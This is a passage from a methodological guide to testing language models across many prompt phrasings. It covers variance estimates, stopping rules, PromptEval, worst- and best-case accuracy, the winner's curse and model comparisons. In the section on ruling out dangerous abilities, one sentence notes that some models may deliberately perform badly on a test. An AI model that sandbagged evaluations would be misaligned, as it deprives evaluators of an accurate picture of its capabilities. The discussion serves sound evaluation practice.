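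Adding judges and prompts can't remove an error they all share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably explained only 15% of the error. Combining the models' ratings made them match pupils' learning less closely. If models misjudge teaching in the same way, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Detecting the shared error requires an outside measure, such as pupils' progress.

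### Why reported shares of variance differ

Published estimates of how much wording matters seem to conflict. On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes under 1% to them.

The two figures measure different things. Romanou and colleagues calculated theirs for each model separately, and it combines phrasing variance, interaction variance and run variance. Messing's figure of under 1% covers only phrasing variance, which arises when a template raises or lowers every item's score. It is also a share of a larger total, because Messing analysed three models together and included the differences in which questions each model could answer.

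The prompts also differed. Messing had a language model write five rewordings, while Brittlebench also used typing errors and padding, which were more damaging.

The invented components from the start of this section show how much the method of counting matters, even for one model and one set of prompts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing variance, as a share of the variance of single scores | 0.0009 / 0.211 | 0.4% |
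| All variation within items, as a share of the variance of single scores | (0.0009 + 0.04 + 0.05) / 0.211 | 43% |
| Phrasing term, as a share of the variance of the average (500 items, 1 phrasing, 1 run) | 0.0009 / 0.00132 | 68% |

All three percentages are correct. The 43% matters to someone who relies on individual answers, and the 68% to someone who reports an average. The 0.4% comes from the same standard deviation of 3 points that required 35 phrasings, even though it looks negligible.

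In Messing's MMLU results, differences between questions made up 43% of the variance, so the best use of a small budget was to test more questions. But single-prompt designs stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions in the pool. In simulations based on these data, spreading the remaining calls over several prompts halved the error for the same budget. For planning a test, the variance components themselves are more useful than the percentages.

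### Starting numbers and a stopping rule

The numbers below are judgements based on the calculations above, for testers who have no pilot data yet. They apply if the tester draws phrasings at random, runs each one once, and repeats some prompts unchanged as a control.

| Purpose | Phrasings to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| See whether wording has a large effect | 10 | Enough to notice a spread of many points, but not to measure it |
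| Estimate an average with reworded templates | 20 | Gives a margin of about 1.4 points if the SD is 3 |
| Estimate an average with separately reworded questions | 1 to 3 per question | The effects of wording shrink as the number of questions grows |
| Measure the spread between templates | 30 | Estimates the SD to within roughly a third |
| Compare two models with close scores | 30, the same for both | Shared effects of wording cancel |
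| Estimate how reliably a model answers one question | 25 | Gives a margin of about 20 points |
| Find a failure that affects 10% of phrasings | 30 | Gives a 95% chance of seeing it |
| Find a failure that affects 5% of phrasings | 60 | Gives a 95% chance of seeing it |
| Check a judge's prompt | 3 to 5, with 2 or 3 judge models | Judges may differ more than wordings do |

For an average, the tester can then continue in batches. Before starting, the tester sets a margin and a maximum number of phrasings, and puts the phrasings in random order. After the first 20, and after every further 10, the tester calculates

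margin so far = *t* × SD / √K

where *t* replaces 1.96 to allow for the uncertain standard deviation. It is 2.09 for 20 phrasings, 2.05 for 30 and 2.02 for 40. If the standard deviation stays at 3 points, the margin is 1.4 points after 20 phrasings, 1.1 after 30 and 0.96 after 40, so a tester aiming for 1 point stops at 40. Checking repeatedly makes it slightly more likely that the test will stop on an unusually low standard deviation. A cautious tester can run one more batch and stop only if the margin is still small enough.

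Testers should decide when to stop based on the margin of error, never on the score. A tester who stops when the preferred model moves ahead will often report a lead that another ten phrasings would have erased. If the test reaches the maximum number of phrasings before the margin of error is small enough, the tester reports the wider margin. A standard deviation above about 10 points in the first batch is a reason to pause and read the answers, because a grading fault or an invalid phrasing is a likely cause.

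A tester who only needs to know whether any phrasing causes a failure can stop at the first confirmed one. To estimate how common failures are, the tester has to run all the planned phrasings, because stopping at the first failure tends to overestimate the rate. For example, if the third phrasing produced the first failure and the tester stopped there, the apparent rate would be one in three, even if only one phrasing in twenty causes a failure.

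## Estimating results for a large set of prompts on a small budget

A table with 100 templates and 1,000 items has 100,000 cells, so filling it takes 100,000 calls even with one run per cell. A tester with a budget of 2,000 calls, enough to run two templates in full, can fill only 2% of the table.

That is plenty for estimating the average. If the 2,000 calls use each template 20 times and each item twice, all templates have equal weight, as do all items, and the remaining error comes from interactions and runs. With the invented variance components from the previous section, the standard error of the table's average is √((0.04 + 0.05) / 2,000), or 0.7 percentage points.

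Individual templates' scores are much harder to estimate. A tester might want the median template's score, or the 5th percentile, the score that only 5% of templates fall below. With 20 results per template, each template's average has a standard error of about 10 points. If the true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true 5th percentile is about 65%, but the 5th percentile of the measured averages would be near 52%. The median would still be close to 70%, because errors that are too high and too low roughly balance.

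### How PromptEval works

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed PromptEval, a method that gets more information from the same small sample. It estimates the score of every template in a pool, for one model and one set of items.

The first step is to choose which cells to fill, using balanced sampling. A program picks a template at random from those with the fewest calls so far. Among the items not yet used with that template, it then picks one at random from those with the fewest calls. It repeats this until the budget runs out. If the program picked 2,000 cells at random instead, about 130 of the 1,000 items would have no results, and most templates would have between 11 and 29 results.

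The next step borrows from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that explains exam results by the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties. In PromptEval, templates take the place of students:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − difficulty))

This is the logistic function, which turns any difference between quality and difficulty into a probability. If a template has quality 1.0 and an item has difficulty 0.2, the difference is 0.8. Since e^−0.8 is 0.449, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or 0.69. The next table adds a second template and two more items.

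| | Difficulty −1.0 | Difficulty 0.2 | Difficulty 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with quality 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Template with quality 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The tester doesn't know the qualities and difficulties, so a program searches for the values that make the observed results most probable. If the formula gives 0.69 for a cell, a correct answer there has probability 0.69 and a wrong one 0.31. The program multiplies the probabilities of the observed results across all the filled cells and adjusts the values until the product is as large as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. Because it accounts for item difficulty, a template that happened to get hard items doesn't look worse than it is.

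The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every template and item its own number, which means estimating 1,100 numbers from 2,000 results. Other versions calculate a template's quality from its features, such as how many colons and line breaks it contains. They can also use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, which Maia Polo and colleagues shorten to 25 numbers per template. Results from one template then help estimate the quality of others with similar features.

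The invented variance components give a rough idea of how much each refinement could help.

| Method, with 20 results per template | Noise in a template's score | Apparent 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.2 points | 52% |
| Separate quality for each template | 6.7 points | 58% |
| Quality calculated from 25 features | 3.4 points | 63% |
| True value | | 65% |

The middle two rows are best cases because they assume that the item difficulties are known exactly, although each is estimated from two results. The third row also assumes that the 25 features fully determine a template's quality.

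PromptEval then fills in the missing cells. Suppose a template was right on 15 of its 20 items, and the formula gives an average chance of 0.71 for the other 980. Its estimated score is

(15 + 980 × 0.71) / 1,000 = 71.1%

Finally, the program sorts the 100 estimated scores. The fifth lowest is the 5th percentile, and the 50th lowest is the median.

### The original tests

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on complete tables by hiding most of the cells and comparing the estimates with the true scores. For MMLU, they ran 15 open models with 100 templates on all 57 subjects. They reused Mizrahi and colleagues' results for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and LMentry, a set of simple language tasks. Those results cover 136 to 259 templates per task.

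The error is the average gap between the true and estimated template scores after sorting each set. If the true scores are 60, 70 and 80 and the estimates are 65, 70 and 72, the error is (5 + 0 + 8) / 3, or about 4.3 points.

Every version of PromptEval beat plain averages of the same balanced samples, and the versions with template features did best overall. Features that counted punctuation and line breaks worked poorly on LMentry, while embeddings worked on all three benchmarks. Estimates of the median were usually accurate with only 200 calls per task, about 1% of the table, but estimates of the extremes needed more calls. Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that PromptEval gives accurate estimates with as many calls as two to four single-prompt evaluations.

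The advantage over plain averages was smaller with only a fifth of the templates (20 for MMLU). The models in these tests are now old, so the results are poor evidence of how sensitive current models are to templates. The reduction in calls depends more on the size of the table than on the age of the model.

### What the full MMLU table showed

The choice of template made little difference to a model's average score across all 57 subjects, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. But within a single subject, most models scored about 10 points higher with the best template than with the worst.

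That 10-point range could appear even if no template were better than another in general. The range of 100 values is typically about five standard deviations, so a range of 10 points implies a standard deviation of about 2. An average MMLU subject has around 250 questions. For that many questions, interactions and run variation alone would give the template averages a standard deviation of √(0.09 / 250), or 1.9 points, using the invented components. The scores also came from a standard automatic grading library, and Hua and colleagues later found that rigid grading can exaggerate the differences between templates.

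No template did well across all models and subjects, either. Within a subject, agreement between the template rankings for different models (Kendall's W) was never much above 0.25. For a single model, agreement between the rankings for different subjects ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. The highest figure was for Gemma 7B, whose top-ranked template had a comma after almost every word. A tester therefore can't assume that template qualities estimated for one model will hold for another.

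### The judge experiment

Maia Polo and colleagues also applied PromptEval to an LLM judge. GPT-4o-mini graded four models' answers to the open-ended instructions in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, using 100 templates for the judge's prompt while the prompts given to the four models stayed the same. With 1,600 of the 80,500 possible judgments for each model, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores across judge templates much more accurately than plain averages did.

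Some judge templates raised the scores of all four models and others lowered them. Such shared shifts don't affect a ranking, but the ranking changed under 36% of the templates. The four models had similar abilities, so that percentage would probably be lower for models that differ more.

### Where PromptEval can fail

The formula assumes that a template with higher quality has a better chance of success on every item, so it can't represent a template that helps with some items and hurts with others. In the earlier invented table with five items, all four phrasings averaged 72%, so the formula would give them equal quality and predict a 55% chance of success on item 4 under each. The actual success rates on that item were 0%, 100%, 100% and 20%. PromptEval's estimates are meant for template scores and can't reliably show whether a model can answer a particular item.

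Scattered interactions largely average out in a template's score, but interactions concentrated in one type of item can cause errors. Suppose a template fails on all 50 items that contain a data table. A sample of 20 items has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them, and the formula would then predict ordinary results for all 50. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes a common extension of the Rasch model that allows some items to be more informative than others. This helps if template quality matters more on some items, but the extended model normally still gives the better template a higher chance of success on every item.

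PromptEval also treats every answer as right or wrong. For scores between 0 and 1, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest choosing a cut-off that keeps the total about the same. The scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 add up to 3, and a cut-off of 0.6 counts three answers as right. But a template that raised the third score from 0.6 to 0.8 would seem to have no effect, because that answer already counted as right. Maia Polo and colleagues also mention using a model for continuous scores instead.

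The method does not check the pool of templates, so its percentiles describe only those 100 prompts. If half of them are near-copies, or some change the task, the estimates will reflect that fault. The earlier checks on phrasings therefore matter just as much here, and Messing also requires every variant to keep the same level of reasoning.

Very small samples are another danger. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PromptEval on 11 open models using mathematics questions. Each pool contained six prompts that a program had found by searching for high scores. The table shows PromptEval's estimates of the best prompt's score for one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

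| Share of cells filled | Calls per item | Estimated score of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 21.2% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 26.5% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 35.3% |
| 100% | 6 | 35.0% |

Across the 11 models, the average estimate was about 10 points below the full-table figure with 5% of the cells and 6 points below it with 10%. From 20% upwards, it was within 1 point. The low estimates came from less than one call per item, well under the two to four that Maia Polo and colleagues recommend, so they don't contradict the original results. But they show that a percentage of cells is a poor way to set the budget when the pool is small. With only six templates, a tester may as well run all of them on every item.

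### Later methods

PromptEval analyses each model and subject separately. *N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) reused PromptEval's MMLU data to test whether results from some models and subjects could help estimate results for others. For example, to estimate how a model's law scores vary over templates, the method can average the law results of models that had similar results on other subjects. The estimates improved with more data, but even the smallest sample included about 30% of all model-subject pairs, each with all 100 templates. That is far more data than PromptEval needs, so the approach suits a tester who already has a large collection of results.

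Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, replace the single difference between quality and difficulty with a sum over several skills:

capability = sum over skills of (model's proficiency × item's demand × rater's sensitivity)

Each rater is a person or a judge model with a particular template, so a judge template can affect some items more than others. The method also handles graded scores. It is designed to predict human ratings from cheap automatic ones, and the experiments don't vary the wording of the items. The same kind of formula could account for templates that affect some items more than others, but it would have more numbers to estimate and so would probably need more calls.

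*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an alternative to balanced sampling that selects each call based on the results so far. This concentrates calls on part of the benchmark, so with a small budget, some items have no results and their estimates come entirely from the starting assumptions. On three of the paper's four benchmarks, the method had reached every item by the time the number of calls was twice the number of items. The method repeats items instead of rewording them, so it is unclear whether it would save calls in a test of phrasings.

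One version of PromptEval trains its embeddings on other models' complete results. This improved some estimates, but it may be less reliable when the new model is stronger than the earlier ones. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that, in that situation, methods that predict a benchmark score from a few items rarely beat the plain average of a random sample. The finding is about items rather than templates, but ordinary embeddings are still the safer choice for a new model.

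### When plain sampling is enough

A tester who wants only an average can use plain sampling instead of PromptEval. Plain sampling is easier to explain and check, and it doesn't depend on the formula being right. The numbers below are judgements for a pool of 100 templates and 1,000 items.

| Aim | Method | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Average over templates | Plain average of a balanced sample | 2,000 |
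| Standard deviation between templates | 30 random templates on the same 500 items, with the noise subtracted | 15,000 |
| Median and quartiles | PromptEval | 2,000 to 4,000 |
| 5th or 95th percentile | PromptEval, then full runs of a few templates near that end | 4,000, plus about 1,000 per template |
| Reliability on one item | Every template on that item | 100 |

The full runs in the fourth row matter because the lowest of 100 noisy estimates is usually low partly by chance. If a template with an estimated score of 58% gets 64% on all 1,000 items, the tester should report 64%. Running two or three randomly chosen templates in full is also a good check on the formula, since large gaps between their estimated and actual scores would cast doubt on the other estimates.

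## Drawing conclusions from the average, worst and best phrasing

A tester can summarise the same table of results in several ways, and the right summary depends on the question.

| Question | Summary |
|---|---|
| How well does the model do in typical use? | Average accuracy: the share of correct answers over all items and phrasings |
| How low could the score be with an unlucky template? | The worst template's score |
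| Can people depend on the model however they word a question? | All-phrasings accuracy: the share of items it gets right under every phrasing |
| What can someone get the model to do? | The best template's score, or any-phrasing accuracy: the share of items it gets right under at least one phrasing |

The worst and best template scores can be very different from the share of items answered correctly under every phrasing or under at least one. In the invented table with five items, all four templates scored 72%, so the average, worst and best template scores are the same. If a cell counts as correct when most of its runs are correct, only item 1 is correct under every phrasing, so all-phrasings accuracy is 20%. Every item is correct under at least one phrasing, so any-phrasing accuracy is 100%.

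Average, worst-case and best-case accuracy can also be far apart in real results. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 37% of questions correctly on average, 25% correctly under every phrasing, and 49% correctly under at least one.

### How the number of phrasings changes the extremes

Adding phrasings makes an average more precise without pushing it up or down. All-phrasings accuracy can only fall as the tester adds phrasings, and any-phrasing accuracy can only rise. If a model has an independent chance *p* of answering correctly under each of K phrasings, then

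chance of being right every time = *p*ᴷ

chance of being right at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

The table applies these formulas to a model that guesses among four options and to one that is right 95% of the time. The last column gives the expected score of the worst template when template scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Phrasings tried | Guesser is right at least once | 95% model is right every time | Worst template |
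|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 | 76% | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 94% | 60% | 65% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.6% | 62% |

If results were independent across phrasings, a model that knows nothing would answer 94% of items correctly in at least one of ten phrasings, and a very good model would answer only 60% correctly in all ten. Real models' results are not independent, because some items are easy or hard in any wording, so the best-case and worst-case scores usually change more slowly than this as phrasings are added. They still change, so either score means little unless the tester reports how many phrasings were used.

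Two tests with different numbers of phrasings can still be compared at a common K. If a model answered an item correctly under *c* of M phrasings, the estimated chance that K of them drawn at random would all succeed is

C(*c*, K) / C(M, K)

where C(M, K) is the number of ways to choose K phrasings from M. For an item that was right under 18 of 20 phrasings, this gives 55% for sets of five and 24% for sets of ten. Averaging over items gives all-phrasings accuracy at that K. For any-phrasing accuracy, the tester replaces *c* with the number of wrong answers and subtracts the result from 1.

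A fixed percentile, such as the 5th, summarizes the low end of template scores better than the minimum because it does not keep falling as more templates are added. PromptEval can estimate the 5th percentile.

The worst and best phrasings of a request can produce very different scores. In an older experiment, reported in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark of everyday tasks. They scored each model by how often GPT-4 Turbo judged its answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama 2 70B's expected score was 29% with one phrasing per request. With all 11 phrasings, including the original, it scored 9% if only the worst phrasing of each request counted and 55% if only the best did.

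The models are long out of date, but the arithmetic is still useful. For a typical request, the 11 scores had a standard deviation of 15.6 points. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 11 is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, which would be 54% here. The actual best-case score was 55%, almost exactly what the mean, the standard deviation and the number of phrasings predict. Some of that standard deviation may come from the judge or random sampling rather than the phrasing.

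Cao and colleagues also found that the worst phrasing for one model was seldom the worst for another. Kendall's W for the rankings of phrasings was 0.24 across seven models. Unrelated rankings from seven models would give about 0.14 on average (one divided by the number of models), so the models agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. A tester therefore can't assume that the worst phrasing for one model is also the worst for another.

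### Consistency in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models can get easy questions right every time. The benchmark has 136 groups of four related prompts, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four prompts in a group correctly on each of four runs (16 results in total).

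For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the two figures were 97.8% and 92.4%. If the 16 results in each group had been independent, it would have passed only 70% of groups (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because repeated runs of the same prompt nearly always agreed. It got a prompt right all four times in 97.5% of cases, barely below its score for a single try.

Failures on different prompts in the same group were much closer to independent. Four independent prompts at 97.5% would all succeed 90.4% of the time, only 2 points below the actual score, and the gap was under 8 points for all the top 12 models. In most groups that these models failed, only one prompt had any failures. For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, rerunning a prompt therefore reveals little, but trying a related prompt can reveal a new failure. Reruns were more informative for weaker models. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall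 came from prompts that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others.

The 86% is not quite an all-phrasings accuracy, because the related prompts may differ in names, pictures or correct answers. It also overstates how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. Even people answered only 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, so few would pass all 16 tests in every group.

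Requiring consistency also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole groups. About 4 of those 29 points came from refusals, which count as failures. The larger gap matters to someone who needs 16 successes in a row, but it doesn't mean one model knows far more than the other.

### Does one correct answer show knowledge?

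Faghih and colleagues argue that any-phrasing accuracy shows latent knowledge, which a model has but doesn't reliably use. They reason that lucky guesses are rare on open questions. For example, a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands of names to choose from.

This argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, as the guesser that scored 94% shows. It is also weaker for open questions than the example suggests, because models can often narrow down the answer. Suppose a model knows the decade in which a bridge opened and picks one of the ten years at random under each phrasing. With nine phrasings, it has a 61% chance of naming the right year at least once, and any-phrasing accuracy would then credit it with knowing the year even though it only knew the decade.

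Their results give a rough idea of how much luck contributes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 1.7B attempted more than three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions but knew very few of the answers. Its average accuracy was 1.4% and its any-phrasing accuracy 4.7%, so repeated attempts added about 3 points, compared with about 12 for GPT-4.1. Luck could add more than 3 points for GPT-4.1, because a stronger model makes better guesses, but much of the 12-point gain probably reflects knowledge, even if some of it is partial.

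The claim is less convincing for TruthfulQA, the dataset on common misconceptions. Many of its questions have only a few plausible answers, such as the misconception and its denial. Without reasoning, Qwen 3 1.7B averaged 18% on this dataset, but its any-phrasing accuracy was 37%.

If a model got a question right only once, a tester can ask it again in 20 new phrasings to check whether the model knows the answer. Suppose the answer is a year. If the correct year comes up six times and no other year more than once, the model has some knowledge of it. If the correct year comes up once among a dozen other years, the first success was probably luck. For a four-option question, the tester could require at least six correct answers out of ten, which random guessing would achieve only 2% of the time.

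Even real latent knowledge may be of little use to someone who needs an answer, because any-phrasing accuracy uses the answer key to pick the successful phrasing for each question, and a user has no answer key. Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge without one by having models paraphrase each question before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 39.4% to 41.8%, still far below 49%, and lowered GPT-4o's from 20.9% to 18.4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 3 points, but its share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it declined to answer less often.

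### Ruling out an ability

A single failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. In Jo's car wash test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the bare question and 100% with a more helpful prompt. This matters most when testers want to rule out a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks it could lead a company to release the model without adequate safeguards.

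*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test setup unless it describes the elicitation, meaning how the testers tried to bring out the ability. The audit cites work by the evaluation group METR in which better elicitation made a much larger difference on some tasks than a newer version of the model did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a company's test result as a lower bound on what its model can do, and recommends publishing the elicitation conditions with the result.

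Testing more phrasings helps, but even 100 identical results can't rule out a different result for 1% or 2% of phrasings. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one phrasing that works and can keep trying.

An attacker can also do much more than paraphrase, for example by adding worked examples, connecting the model to tools or training it further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy half marks on this point. The policy lists prompt engineering, further training and tool use, but doesn't explain why the company's efforts would match a real attacker's. Some models may also deliberately do badly on a test, and paraphrasing may not reveal that.

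Finding no success in 300 prompts, with tools and after further training on similar tasks, is useful, but it doesn't establish the much stronger claim that the model can't do the task. One success is enough to show an ability, provided the tester has ruled out a lucky guess, a prompt that gives the answer away and a grading error.

### Revising a prompt

People who build products with language models often use test results to improve a prompt over several rounds. Changing one feature of the prompt at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the score, but it can miss interactions between features.

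| | No worked example | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| **No format rule** | 60% | 68% |
| **Format rule** | 70% | 62% |

Each addition alone improves the score by 8 or 10 points, so a developer who tested them separately might adopt both, but together they improve it by only 2 points. The developer can find this out by crossing the features (testing every combination).

Crossing the features also uses more of the calls to estimate each effect. With three features and 800 calls, a developer can test all eight combinations 100 times each. Each feature is present in half of the calls, so its average effect comes from comparing 400 calls with 400. If the developer instead tested a baseline and three prompts that each change one feature, each prompt would get 200 calls, and each effect would come from comparing 200 calls with 200. But the number of combinations doubles with each added feature,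 so six features require 64 prompts.

A prompt change that improves results on one task can worsen them on another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small open models on three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check with a basic prompt, with general rules added to the user's prompt, and with a fuller system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message).

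| Model and task | Basic prompt | General rules added | Fuller system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The same general rules raised Qwen 2.5's extraction score by 18 cases and lowered its document score by 17. With 30 cases and one run of each, changes of that size are unlikely to be chance, but changes of three or four cases could be. With the basic prompt, the models often failed extraction because they put extra text around the data. The document checks tested for citation marks and expected words, so an answer could fail without being false. The results are good evidence that a prompt change needs testing on every task it will affect, but weak evidence about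 which rules to use.

Commey recommends rerunning a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases after every change and keeping numbered versions of the prompts. A useful log also records the reason for each change, the model version and settings, the score, and the items that went from right to wrong. Failed attempts belong in the log too, because the number of prompts tried affects how much to trust the best prompt's score.

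Developers can optimise prompts for stability as well as accuracy. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise prompts for labelling medical records. One version selected prompts for accuracy alone, and another also penalised prompts if paraphrasing them changed the answers. The penalty reduced such changes in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For Llama 4 Maverick on one yes-or-no task, the share of answers that changed fell from 31% to 4%, but accuracy also fell, from 63% to 53%. A stability score is of little use without an accuracy score, because a prompt that makes a model answer "yes" to everything is perfectly stable.

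### Why the winning prompt looks too good

Suppose a developer writes ten prompts that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own 200 items. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The highest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring prompt will therefore score about 75%, which is 5 points too high, even though the developer tested every prompt correctly. The expected error is 1.8 points with two prompts and 8.1 with 100.

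Testing all ten prompts on the same 200 items helps because an easy set of items then raises every prompt's score, not just one prompt's. With the invented variance components from earlier, the winner would look 3.3 points better than the average prompt instead of 5.

Using the same data both to choose a prompt and to report its score causes an error that statisticians call the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this happens even though the model learns nothing from the test items.

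If some prompts really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. With independent errors, the expected overstatement is

(noise variance / total variance) × standard deviation of the measured scores × expected maximum

where the expected maximum is 1.54 for ten prompts. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise is 3.2 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The winner appears to be 6.8 points above the average prompt, but only 3.1 of those points are real.

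The same error can build up over several rounds of revision. Suppose a revision lowers accuracy by 3 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 3 points. The revision will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured change will be 4.6 points too favourable on average. A developer who keeps every revision that scores higher will therefore accept some harmful ones and believe they helped.

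A developer can avoid this problem by holding back some items until the end. With 500 items, the developer might use 300 to revise the prompt and 200 for one final test of the best prompt. If the claim also covers other people's wordings, the developer should hold back some phrasings too, drawn at random before the first round of revision. Anyone who sees the final score and then revises the prompt again needs new items for the next final test.

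### Choosing a configuration to win a benchmark

Selection can also be deliberate. Messing cites evidence that 27 private variants of Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena before its launch, and that only the best score became public. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and it turns the votes into Elo ratings like those of chess players. The expected gain from such a choice is

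expected maximum of K values × standard deviation of the noise

Messing estimated this gain by repeatedly resampling 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches. The last column shows the results projected to the number of votes a model typically has at launch.

| Scoring method | Gain from the best of 27, in these matches | Gain at launch (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 Elo points | 10 |
| One judge model, one judge prompt | 56 | 41 |
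| Three judge models, five judge prompts | 32 | 7 |

A lead of 56 Elo points means winning about 58% of matches, which is easily enough to pass a close rival. When people do the scoring, more votes nearly eliminate the gain from trying several variants. They don't when there is only one judge and one prompt, because more votes don't reduce the noise from the choice of judge and prompt. Averaging over several judges and prompts is therefore a good defence, but the developer still needs to disclose how many variants it tried.

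### Comparing two models

When both models answer the same items in the same phrasings, the paired differences in their scores show whether one model's lead is larger than chance would explain. The scores below are invented.

| Phrasing | Model X | Model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| B | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| C | 74 | 73 | 1 |
| D | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| E | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| F | 69 | 69 | 0 |
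| Mean | 70 | 68 | 2 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.4/√6, or 0.58. With six phrasings the multiplier is 2.57, and the 95% interval for X's lead runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the tester treated the columns as unrelated, the interval would run from −1.9 to 5.9, and X's lead would seem possibly due to chance. Pairing the scores by phrasing helps because both models do well under C and badly under D.

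This interval applies only to new phrasings of the same items. To find out whether X would also lead on new items, the tester averages each model's results over the phrasings of each item, then takes the difference between the two models. With 500 items and a standard deviation of 30 points in these differences, the standard error is 1.3 points and the new interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6. The tester can then say that X is better on this benchmark, but not that it is better on similar questions.

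Small leads often disappear when the interval includes more sources of error. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks in which a program called a harness gives the model its instructions and tools. The published intervals, which cover only reruns of the same tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Intervals that also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness overlapped for all 16. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model is better than the one ranked just below it, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, and comparing their scores task by task is a more sensitive test.

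A tester who wants to compare models at their best, each with a prompt tuned for it, needs to try the same number of prompts on each model and run the final test on held-back items. If one developer tries 50 equally good prompts and another tries five, all with a true accuracy of 70% and each tested on a separate set of 200 items, the first developer's best score will be about 3.5 points higher on average from selection alone.

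### A reporting checklist

Readers need the following details to interpret the result of a multi-prompt test:

- the exact model version, the date, the settings and the grader, including the wording of any judge prompt
- the phrasings themselves, where they came from and who or what checked their meaning
- the number of items, phrasings and runs
- the average with its 95% interval, and whether the interval covers new items, new phrasings or both
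- the standard deviation between templates, if the tester reworded a template
- any worst, best, all-phrasings or any-phrasing figure with its K, and what guessing would have scored
- refusals and unreadable answers, counted separately
- how many prompts the tester tried before the final one, and whether the final test used held-back items and phrasings
- for a claim that a model can't do something, everything the testers did to help it succeed

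## Measuring repetition

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the tester measures how similar the answers are. Repetition takes three forms, and the tester needs a separate sample to measure each one.

| Form | Answers to collect | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one answer | One run for each of many prompts | Parts of the same answer |
| Among runs of one prompt | 20 runs of the identical prompt | The 20 answers |
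| Among phrasings of one request | One run of each of 20 phrasings | The 20 answers |

Twenty runs per prompt is a judgement call. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) used 10, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 50.

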